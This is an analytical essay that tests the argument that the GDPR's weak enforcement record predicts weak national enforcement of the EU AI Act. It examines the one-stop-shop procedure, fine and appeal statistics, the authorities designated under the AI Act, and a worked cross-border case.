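# The enforcement deficit argument: what the GDPR's record implies for the EU AI Act

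## How the two laws are enforced, and what the argument claims

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies collect and use personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Both laws apply in all 27 member states and rely heavily on authorities that the member states set up, staff and fund.

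Privacy and civil liberties groups, among them noyb, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Access Now, have complained for years that these authorities enforce the GDPR too slowly and too timidly against the largest technology companies. The enforcement deficit argument carries the complaint over to the AI Act. In plain words: the EU wrote a strong data protection law and enforced it weakly. It has now written a strong AI law and handed much of the work to national authorities again, so it should expect the same result. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

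1. Authorities under-enforced the GDPR.
2. The causes lay in the GDPR's enforcement system: scarce staff and money, a "one-stop-shop" that sends a company's cross-border cases through a single country's authority, and procedures that differ from country to country.
3. The AI Act shares those features.
4. Nothing in the AI Act offsets them.

Therefore, authorities will probably under-enforce the AI Act too.

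This is an argument by analogy from a single precedent, the GDPR. Its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false, which is why the conclusion includes the word "probably". How probable the conclusion is depends on whether the two laws are alike in the ways that caused the GDPR's enforcement problems. Both let a regulator demand documents, order changes and impose fines, but almost every regulatory law does the same, so this similarity doesn't support the conclusion.

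The argument would be weaker if the GDPR's record turned out better than its critics allow, or if the trouble came from something specific to data protection, such as the GDPR's vague terms or one national regulator's choices. It would also be weaker if the AI Act lacked a feature named in premise 2, and the Act does lack one, since it has no one-stop-shop for national authorities. Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to refute, because a single effective remedy would disprove it. The obvious candidate is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots).

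### What counts as an enforcement deficit

An enforcement deficit is a lasting gap between what a law requires and what authorities detect, decide and sanction. A slow first year is weak evidence of one, because every new regulator needs time to hire people and open files.

An enforcement deficit is a failing in how authorities respond to non-compliance by companies, and is distinct from the non-compliance itself. In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a student working paper from Stanford Law School, Zhou (2025) treats compliance as what companies do beforehand to avoid enforcement, and enforcement as compelling those that did not comply voluntarily. Compliance and enforcement affect each other, since a company that expects no investigation has less reason to obey. But if most companies obey a law anyway, authorities may open few cases without any deficit.

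An enforcement deficit also differs from a gap in a law's scope. The AI Act puts no obligations on minimal-risk systems, so an authority that takes no action against one under the Act has not failed to enforce it. These systems make up about 85% of all AI systems, according to an estimate that the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page dates to the drafting of the proposal. However, a lack of readiness to enforce rules can also delay when they apply. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or in products such as medical devices. Legislators gave the late establishment of national authorities as one reason. Counting only unenforced obligations would miss this effect, because the postponed rules do not yet apply.

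A low number of fines does not establish a deficit either, because authorities can also use Article 58 of the GDPR to issue reprimands, order a company to change its practices, ban the processing of data or suspend transfers abroad. An order that stops an unlawful practice may achieve more than a fine that a large company can absorb. Enforcement may also be weak despite a high number of fines, if authorities fine mostly small local firms or if the largest companies contest their fines in court for years.

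### The one-stop-shop, step by step

Each member state has at least one data protection authority (DPA), an independent public body that enforces the GDPR on its territory. Without some rule for sharing cases, a company active across the Union could face 27 investigations of the same practice. The one-stop-shop is that rule. It covers cross-border processing, which under the EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ* (2020) means processing that takes place in more than one country, or that substantially affects people in more than one. The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, on which the national DPAs sit together. A case proceeds as follows:

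1. A person lodges a complaint with a DPA, usually the one at home. That DPA must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and inform the complainant of progress "within a reasonable period". DPAs can also open cases on their own initiative.
2. The DPA of the country where the company has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority. It investigates, and it is the company's only contact on the matter. If the case concerns only one country, the DPA there may keep it, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.
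3. The lead authority writes a draft decision and sends it to the other DPAs concerned.
4. Those DPAs have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
5. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority. Failing that, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie.
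6. The lead authority issues its final decision to the company, on the basis of the Board's ruling and within a month of receiving it.

Nearly all the GDPR's fixed time limits apply at the end of the procedure. The investigation and drafting take most of the work, but the GDPR sets no number of days for them and requires the lead authority to submit its draft "without delay". The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2021 on the application of Article 65(1)(a) GDPR* (2021) explain that even the Board's one-month time limit starts only once its chair and the lead authority have judged the file complete. Other authorities cannot object until there is a draft, so they have to wait unless exceptional circumstances justify an urgency procedure. They can also cause delays, and the Irish DPA reported waiting several months for others to send it complaint files.

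DPAs reach consensus in the vast majority of cross-border cases, according to the EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities* page. So if delay is common, most of it must arise before step 5.

Zhou recounts a case against Meta that went through the whole process. Shortly before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the company rewrote the terms that Facebook and Instagram users must accept. It then argued that those terms were a contract, which gave it a legal basis for using people's data to personalise advertising without separate consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority, accepted this in its draft decision. Other DPAs objected that this reading reduced the GDPR to "a pro forma instrument". The EDPB overruled the Irish authority, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023.

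The procedure corrected the draft, but only after more than four and a half years. The case also fits premise 2 poorly. Scarce money may explain why an authority takes years to produce a draft, but not why this one read the law more leniently than its peers, and a larger budget would not have changed that reading.

EU legislators have accepted part of the criticism of GDPR enforcement. In December 2025 they published a regulation that the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* describes as a response to slow complaint handling and inconsistent national procedures. Authorities will have 12 months for simple cross-border cases and 15 for complex ones, with extensions possible, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*. These deadlines apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

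### Who enforces the AI Act, and from when

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Act's arrangement a "hybrid" of national and central enforcement. Each member state must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Once systems are on the market, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the systems, order corrections or withdrawals, and impose fines. It is the nearest counterpart to a DPA. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for the Commission and the public.

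The Commission, through the AI Office, has sole charge of the rules on general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has also had sole charge of two groups of AI systems. The first group contains systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The second contains systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as the EU's platform law defines them. The EU's Omnibus excludes some systems from the first group, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

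Different authorities can therefore oversee products built on the same model. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model answers to the AI Office, but another firm that builds a recruitment tool on that model answers to a national authority. So does an unrelated employer who uses either product.

Under the AI Act, no national authority takes the lead for a company across the Union, as the Irish DPA does for Meta under the GDPR. The European AI Board, on which each member state has a seat, advises and coordinates but cannot overrule a national authority in a particular case, as the EDPB can. Premise 3 needs a qualification because the AI Act keeps the GDPR's reliance on national authorities and national budgets but not its one-stop-shop.

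The Act takes effect in stages. The Omnibus moved several of the dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, for example that chatbots must disclose that they are AI; national and EU enforcement of the rules already in application |
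| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content extends to generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and education (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

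As the first and third rows show, companies had to respect the prohibitions from February 2025, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement a year and a half later. This delay was planned, so the lack of action by authorities during it is poor evidence of a deficit.

High-risk rules make up most of the Act's text and will make up most of the national authorities' work. The Commission had wanted to start them only after it had confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will begin whether or not the standards and tools are available. Until then, evidence on national enforcement of these rules can only concern preparation. Many high-risk systems already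 on the market when the rules start will also be exempt, because they need to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Where the comparison came from

Commentators were drawing lessons from the GDPR for newer digital laws before the AI Act became law. In September 2021, Suzanne Vergnolle's *Enforcement of the DSA and the DMA*, published on Verfassungsblog, did so for two bills then under negotiation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries and the content they carry, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers the conduct of the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. Vergnolle did not discuss the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed that April.

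Vergnolle's main example was WhatsApp. In 2016 the company announced that it would share user data with Facebook, its owner. The Irish DPA, which led the case under the GDPR, sent a draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020 but could not reach agreement with them. The EDPB settled the dispute in July 2021, and the final decision followed on 2 September, the day before her article appeared. Meanwhile, WhatsApp had changed its privacy policy again. The Hamburg DPA issued an emergency ban on Facebook's use of WhatsApp data and asked the EDPB to extend it across the EU. The EDPB found no urgency and asked the Irish DPA to investigate, without setting a timetable. Vergnolle observed that the eventual decision might not address what the company was doing by then.

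She concluded that legislators who concentrate oversight in one institution must make sure it is capable of doing the job, not that the EU should simply take enforcement away from national authorities. She saw merit in the DSA's deadlines, under which a referral made on 1 January would yield a decision by 1 August at the latest, whereas Luxembourg's DPA took more than three years to decide a case against Amazon. But she warned that the Commission, as the DMA's sole enforcer, could become a bottleneck too if it lacked staff and technical skill. This warning is directly relevant to premise 4 because it applies to the AI Office as much as to any other central enforcer.

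Zhou extended the comparison to the AI Act in 2025 and reached a conclusion close to the argument's. Because both laws rely on national authorities, she concludes that the AI Act will likely suffer many of the same problems, above all inconsistent enforcement. Member states have wide freedom in designing their authorities, and she contrasts Spain's single body with a Finnish plan to use ten existing ones. Neither law requires authorities to publish their decisions, and in 2025 there were no guidelines for calculating fines under the AI Act. In her view, the AI Act's lack of a one-stop-shop makes matters worse, since companies and regulators must deal with many authorities at once. However, without a lead authority, a regulator in one country can act against a system on its own market without waiting for a draft decision from another.

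Part of her case rests on the weak kind of resemblance, that both sets of authorities can investigate, order corrections and impose fines. The stronger part concerns money, expertise and procedure, but it was a prediction, since the AI Act had no enforcement record in 2025. She also grants two differences that favour the AI Act. Its risk categories let authorities concentrate on the most dangerous systems, although classifying systems will take up some of the time saved. And because the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, she expects enforcement there to be consistent. The Omnibus has since enlarged the Office's share of the work, which makes this second difference more important than when she wrote. Having a single enforcer does more to prevent inconsistency than delay, because an understaffed one can still keep everyone waiting, as Vergnolle feared the Commission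 would under the DMA.

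## Was the GDPR under-enforced, and why?

Critics of GDPR enforcement are angriest about a few investigations into large technology companies. But their best-known statistic covers every case that DPAs handle, from unanswered requests for personal data to Facebook's advertising. It is much weaker evidence for premise 1 than the record of the large investigations.

### The 1.3% figure

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) analyses figures that the EDPB collects from national data protection authorities. It reports that an average of 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and investigations the authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate at 6.84% and the Netherlands the lowest at 0.03%.

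noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits, uses Spain as an example. In 2022 the Spanish DPA received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, and 378 divided by 15,128 is about 2.5%. Spain also issued 3.7 million speeding tickets that year, even without counting the Basque Country and Catalonia. noyb concludes that DPAs are uniquely reluctant to punish. But a speeding ticket normally starts from a measured offence, whereas a complaint is only an allegation. The 3.7 million is also a bare count of penalties, since nobody knows how many drivers were speeding.

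The 2.5% rate compares fines with all complaints, but showing under-enforcement would require comparing them with complaints about real breaches serious enough to deserve a fine, which nobody has counted. Several DPAs consider most of the complaints they receive trivial and unfounded, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). If, purely for illustration, this were true of four in five Spanish complaints, there would be 378 fines for about 3,000 valid complaints, a rate of 12.5%. Authorities also group similar complaints together, so one fine can answer several of them.

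Many cases end in something other than a fine. In 2022 the Spanish DPA issued 774 decisions imposing a corrective measure, about twice its number of fines. Across all countries, DPAs have resolved more than 20,000 complaints through amicable settlement. France fined in only 0.10% of cases, but one of those fines, on Google in 2019, was €50 million.

The Commission's country figures are more worrying than noyb's average. In 2022 German authorities adopted 3,261 decisions with corrective measures and received 32,300 complaints, a ratio of about 10%. The Dutch authority adopted 17 such decisions and received 13,133 complaints, a ratio of about 0.1%. National authorities may count complaints and measures differently, but it is hard to believe that German complaints are nearly eighty times as likely to have merit as Dutch ones.

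Trivial complaints can't explain why so few of noyb's own cases were decided either. The organisation had filed more than 800 by May 2023, according to its *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). Authorities had not decided 85.9% of them, and over 58% had been waiting for more than 18 months. Only 3.9% had ended in a legal ruling by a DPA. Few of these complaints are likely to be frivolous, since a specialist organisation prepared them. But they aren't a typical sample, because noyb often takes on large companies over contested points of law, and such cases take longer.

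### The large cross-border cases

Ireland is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, so its record largely determines how the GDPR works against the biggest companies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved about three and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. Some of the cases stayed open much longer, which suggests that the delays were more than a slow start. Consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in 2018 and still had no decision in June 2025, according to BEUC's *Partial gains for consumers in new rules on GDPR enforcement* (2025).

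The second study, ICCL's *5 years* (2023), found that other countries' authorities, voting on the EDPB, had overruled 67% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level investigations. ICCL first published a figure of 75%, which still circulates, but corrected it on 31 May 2023 after the EDPB added a missing decision to its public register. The sample is so small that this one decision lowered the figure by eight points, from six out of eight to six out of nine.

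The sample is small, but Ireland stands out. ICCL counted a decision as overruled if the EDPB had issued a binding decision on it, and found only one such case outside Ireland. The European Commission reports that the Board sided at least partly against the lead authority in all nine disputes it had settled by late 2023. A lead authority that takes a dispute to the Board can therefore expect to lose at least in part, and Ireland did so far more often than its peers.

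ICCL also found that 63% of the 160 enforcement measures in EU-level cases up to late 2022 were reprimands. This is weaker evidence of under-enforcement, because a reprimand may be the right response to a minor breach by a small firm.

ICCL and the Commission disagree about amicable settlements. According to ICCL, the Irish authority used them to conclude 83% of the cross-border complaints it received, and 87% of such complaints concerned the same eight technology companies. ICCL objects that settlement is unsuitable for repeat offenders and for practices that affect many people. The Commission praises settlement for resolving complaints quickly and to the complainant's satisfaction. Both could be right about the same case if a company gives the complainant what they asked for but goes on treating everyone else as before.

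### Fines imposed and fines paid

The obvious reply to the critics is that the fines have become very large. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, the highest GDPR fine to date according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). DLA Piper counted €7.1 billion in fines across the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom between May 2018 and January 2026. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of this, including eight of the ten largest fines. It fined Google €403 million in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

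noyb sees the Meta fine as proof that enforcement does not work. noyb points out that the case took more than ten years and that its chair, Max Schrems, had to litigate against the Irish authority three times, at an estimated cost of over €10 million. About half of that decade fell before the GDPR applied, so the one-stop-shop cannot be to blame for all of the delay. noyb also calculates that its own litigation produced almost 40% of all GDPR fines by value from 2018 to 2023, or €1.69 billion out of €4.29 billion. Nearly all of that came from two cases against Meta, so it shows how much the total depended on one persistent complainant in a few very large cases.

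Companies have paid less than 0.5% of the fines Ireland has imposed. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Irish authority had collected barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion by September 2026. Irish fines become payable only once a court has confirmed them, and an appeal can delay this for years. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and a court there did not dismiss the company's first appeal until March 2025.

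Orders can run into the same difficulty. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend data transfers to China unless it brought them into line with the GDPR. By June 2026 the commission was reconsidering the order after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

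The Commission gives appeal rates for only a few countries. Companies and other organisations challenged all 26 decisions that found an infringement in Romania, and 23% of those in the Netherlands. Challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, at 39%. The EU's highest court now also allows companies to contest the EDPB's binding decisions directly, as the National Law Review explains.

Any fair system allows appeals, and an authority has still imposed a fine even if the company appeals it. But years of delay make the penalty easier to discount. *Five years under the EU GDPR* (Massé, 2023), written for the digital rights group Access Now, describes companies that work out their risk of being fined and then choose which obligations to meet. The Commission's report is more favourable and says that large fines have led companies to take data protection seriously, but neither report measures compliance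 directly.

The evidence therefore supports Premise 1 well for large cross-border cases, at least until 2023, and less well for routine complaints. Ireland's more recent record is mixed. In 2025 its regulator concluded 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more than the year before, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. It also completed four large inquiries, although the TikTok fine made up nearly all of the €530.77 million in resulting penalties. Overall, it received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734, so its backlog grew.

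### Why enforcement fell short

In Premise 2, the causes of the enforcement deficit are scarce resources, the one-stop-shop and differing national procedures. Some critics add another cause, which is that authorities did not want to act.

The evidence that scarce resources caused under-enforcement comes mainly from the authorities themselves. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of DPAs from all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that too little money and too few staff kept DPAs from fully carrying out their mandates. Regulators have an interest in saying so, but they also described a mechanism that makes the claim credible. The GDPR obliges DPAs to handle every complaint, and complainants can go to court if a DPA doesn't, so a flood of minor complaints takes up staff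 who might otherwise investigate serious breaches on their own initiative.

ICCL changed its mind about whether a lack of funding explains weak enforcement. In 2021 it called DPAs underfunded and noted that only 9.7% of their 2,950 full-time staff were technology specialists. Two years later, it wrote that lack of funding "does not appear to be the primary cause", since the authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016 and Ireland's ranked among the top five. noyb makes the same argument about the Netherlands, where the DPA's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines.

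The European Commission found that between 2020 and 2024 all but one DPA received more money and all but two gained staff, yet only five considered their staffing adequate. Workloads were also rising, and new investigators take years to produce decisions in large cases. Ireland's DPA increased its staff by 79%, more than any other country's, and its largest fines all date from this period or later. The extra staff don't fully explain those fines, however, because the EDPB forced Ireland to toughen several of the decisions.

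FRA and ICCL disagree less than it seems, because they examined different things. FRA asked about the whole range of work in 27 countries, while ICCL focused mainly on a few large cases in one. A lack of resources plausibly explains backlogs and missing investigations at small authorities, ten of which had budgets under €2 million in 2022, but it is a poor explanation for Ireland's lenient draft decisions.

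For those cases, critics more often blame the one-stop-shop. Access Now's *Four years under the EU GDPR* (Massé, 2022) argues that it leaves a few authorities with most of the cross-border work, and that the Irish authority often decided the scope of a case alone and involved its peers late or inadequately. Two complaints that noyb filed on 25 May 2018 offer a rough test. They challenged Google and Meta for making users accept new terms to keep using a service. The French DPA could handle the Google complaint itself because the company did not yet have an EU headquarters that took the relevant decisions. It fined Google in 2019, while the Meta case went to Ireland and took until 2023.

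Other complaints show that delay is not just an Irish problem. The dates and amounts below come from noyb:

| Company | Fined by | Complaint | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France | May 2018 | 2019 | €50 million |
| Meta (including WhatsApp) | Ireland | May 2018 | January 2023 | €395 million |
| Criteo (advertising) | France | December 2018 | June 2023 | €40 million |
| Spotify | Sweden | 2019 | June 2023 | €5 million |
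| Netflix | Netherlands | January 2019 | December 2024 | €4.75 million |
| Xandr (advertising) | Norway | 2020 | October 2026 | €8.5 million |

France fined Google quickly but took four and a half years to decide the Criteo case. Ireland's concentration of large companies cannot explain the Criteo delay, or the delays in Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway. noyb won all these cases, so they may not be typical.

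National procedure is a more likely cause of some of these delays. The GDPR requires authorities to cooperate, but they do so largely under their own countries' administrative law. Massé reports that this prevents some lead authorities from sharing drafts or details of an investigation with their counterparts. noyb adds that the French and Swedish authorities do not treat complainants as parties to their own cases, and that in Poland complainants have to travel to Warsaw to photograph their file.

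The legal scholars Giulia Gentile and Orla Lynskey argue in *Deficient by Design?* (2022) that the fault lies in the cross-border procedure itself, not only in how particular authorities apply it. If they are right, a larger budget or new leadership at Ireland's Data Protection Commission would leave much of the problem in place.

noyb puts most weight on unwillingness. In its view, the authorities have the powers they need and lack the political will to confront large companies. This is hard to prove, because a regulator that reads the law leniently may simply believe that its reading is correct. The EDPB's repeated rulings against Ireland are the best evidence for noyb's view, but they show disagreement more clearly than motive. To the extent that unwillingness did cause the deficit, the comparison with the AI Act is weaker, because an authority's attitude depends on the people who run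 it and the government that appoints them more than on the text of the law.

### The attempted repair

The European Parliament and Council's 2025 regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* addresses the procedural causes but leaves the GDPR's substance and the one-stop-shop in place. Its main changes come in the early stages of a cross-border case:

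1. The DPA that receives a complaint decides whether it is admissible, and must forward it to the presumed lead authority within six weeks. That authority has another six weeks to confirm that it is in charge.
2. Within three months of confirming, the lead authority must send the other DPAs a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation. They normally have four weeks to comment.
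3. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB to decide it.
4. The lead authority must submit its draft decision within 15 months of confirming its role. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Under a simplified procedure the limit is 12 months, with up to two more where national law requires extra proceedings.
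5. If other DPAs object to the draft, the lead authority has three months to revise it or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

The second and third steps may matter more than the deadlines. A narrow investigation used to be difficult to widen by the time other authorities saw a draft, but they can now contest its scope near the start. The EDPB must also publish yearly figures on how many cross-border cases authorities open and conclude and how long the cases take, which is part of what ICCL asked for in 2021.

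The deadlines are fairly soft. A late decision remains valid, although a court must take missed deadlines into account when a complainant sues over inaction. If the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, a DPA that had already warned that action was needed can impose temporary measures in its own country. Even if every deadline is met, a complex case that uses the full extension and ends in a dispute before the EDPB could last a little over three years. That would be shorter than the four and a half years the Meta case took, but Massé had proposed eight months from complaint to draft. She had also wanted the rules to cover domestic cases, which they do not.

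noyb campaigned against the regulation while legislators were negotiating it. In noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, the group complained that the text would create roughly ten types of procedure and hear the parties too late. It also attacked a proposal by the member states for a deadline of up to 33 months, when authorities reported taking about eight on average. It feared that slow authorities would treat the limit as permission. The final text is stricter than that proposal, but noyb's complaint about complexity still applies. In May 2025 the group warned that it might ask the EU courts to annul the rules, according to MLex's *Noyb criticizes EU GDPR procedural rule changes, warns of court challenge* (2025).

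EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb and Access Now, judged the final text more evenly. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), it welcomes the deadline for draft decisions and the requirement that every complaint end in a decision. It objects mainly that lead authorities keep too much discretion and can withhold documents from complainants on broad confidentiality grounds.

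The regulation does not address the authorities' funding. In a statement that the Council of the EU circulated before adoption, the Czech Republic supported the new rules but regretted that rigid deadlines would further burden authorities already taking on work under other digital laws. It is too early to tell whether the deadlines work. They apply only from April 2027, so the first 15-month limit cannot expire before July 2028, seven months after the AI Act's first high-risk rules take effect.

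## Does national enforcement of the AI Act repeat the pattern?

Premise 3 is that the AI Act shares the features that weakened GDPR enforcement. This is only partly true. National authorities look short of resources, and the AI Act divides the work among more bodies than the GDPR does, but no lead authority can become a bottleneck as Ireland's did.

### Who has named an authority

Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. In late June, the European Commission reminded every government of the deadline in a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) that, a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use.

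By March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for only eight countries, according to Marcelin. That figure is a poor measure of readiness. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final national adoption. It also leaves Denmark blank, although a Danish law naming authorities took effect on the day of the deadline.

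According to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority as of 17 June 2026. Twelve more had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither. Three of the nine (Italy, Slovenia and Finland) passed their laws after the deadline, so at most six states met it.

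Even a designated authority may lack the power to act. The tracker counts Ireland among the nine, but Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) lists it among ten countries whose implementing laws, which define the authorities' powers and the sanctions they can impose, were still proposals in June. Only four of the 21 countries surveyed, including Denmark, had a national AI law in force. Yet in August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor or route for complaints. Perhaps the Danish law does not cover the transparency rules that began to apply that month.

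The latest count, in Cabas Arráiz's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (2026), looks better. It lists 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of 1 September, with only Bulgaria and Iceland lacking a defined model. Some of this progress may not be real, because the database lists a model for Austria and Belgium, where the tracker showed only plans in June.

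The Commission can take a government to court for failing to name an authority. Agence Europe reported that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent formal letters to six states about two months after the deadline. Under the EU's deforestation law it took almost three years, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The Commission says it has urged governments to prioritise implementing the AI Act. Eleven months after that Act's deadline, the Commission's July 2026 package of infringement decisions contained no AI Act case in the digital section.

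This remedy is slow. In the same package, the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice over a cybersecurity law, some 20 months after its first letters to them. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in January 2027 would reach the court around September 2028, and all the high-risk rules will apply by then.

### Staff and money

The AI Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. The provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, also requires governments to report on their authorities' money and staff by August 2025 and every two years afterwards. The Commission passes these reports to the European AI Board, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders have little information about these resources.

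When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across the EU. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022) called this far too small in light of the GDPR. Data protection authorities (DPAs) had 2,950 staff in 2021, more than four times the Commission's upper estimate. But the workloads differ, because DPAs, unlike AI Act authorities, must handle every complaint they receive.

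In December 2025 the AI Office named national authorities' limited resources as a key challenge, according to the Austrian chamber of commerce's *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (WKO, 2025). The Office had an interest in the question, because the Commission had just proposed the Omnibus, which would give the Office some of those authorities' work.

### One regulator or fifteen

Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and single point of contact. Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, made its enterprise minister the single point of contact, and planned to hand coordination to a new National AI Office by August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the Irish government described itself as one of the few fully ready to enforce the Act.

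A worker with a complaint has one office to contact in Cyprus. In Ireland, the worker has to find out which of 15 authorities is responsible, or ask the single point of contact, but may end up with a regulator that knows the industry. Most countries have chosen something closer to the Irish model. Cabas Arráiz puts the share at 67%, but the classification is rough. It treats the Netherlands as centralised, although a draft Dutch law would spread the work over ten authorities.

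The kind of regulator also varies. Cullen International found in April 2026 that nine of the countries it surveyed had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development, who must now regulate businesses whose growth the ministry promotes. Enforcement of the GDPR varied widely even though DPAs have much the same mandate, and the AI Act starts with a more varied set of regulators. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

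Critics of the AI Act's complexity can also cite the far larger count in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS. The count covers both specialised AI regulators and the bodies that already inspect ordinary products, because a toy or a lift may contain AI. It includes Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS separately counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights.

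The 2,000 figure exaggerates the problem. CMS lists 38 product categories, and several, such as crystal glass, tobacco and textile labelling, fall outside the product laws the AI Act covers. Many of the remaining bodies will rarely encounter an AI system. The 41 figure is closer to the number of authorities a typical AI company might face, though it would deal with only a few of them.

### A cross-border case without a lead authority

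Suppose an Irish company sells software that analyses employees' faces and voices on video calls and scores their mood. Employers in France and Poland buy it. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The case would run as follows, provided the company did not build the tool on its own general-purpose model, which would put the AI Office in charge:

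1. The French market surveillance authority opens an investigation, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. It does not have to wait for Ireland, and the Polish authority can investigate at the same time. The Act sets no time limit for this stage.
2. If the French authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. It also informs the Commission and the other member states, because the tool is on sale outside France. The company must take corrective action everywhere in the EU.
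3. If the company does not comply, the French authority provisionally bans or restricts the tool in France and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission and the other states' authorities have 30 days to object. If none does, the French measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere, including Poland's, must restrict the tool too.
5. Suppose Ireland objects that the tool serves a safety purpose. The Commission consults the French authority and the company, and must decide within 60 days of France's notification.
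6. If the Commission upholds the French measure, all member states must act against the tool. If it does not, France must lift the measure.

For breaches other than banned practices, the 30 days become three months and the 60 days become six months. Fines follow national law and do not depend on this procedure. France could also fine the French employer, since the ban covers using such a tool as well as selling it.

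On paper, a dispute over a banned system takes two months from notification to decision. In the WhatsApp case, about seven months passed between Ireland's draft and the EDPB's ruling. More importantly, a company cannot rely on a slow or lenient regulator at home to protect it, because any country where it sells can act against it. ICCL warned in 2022 that companies from outside the EU might appoint their representative in a country with a lax authority, but that choice would protect them less than it does under the GDPR.

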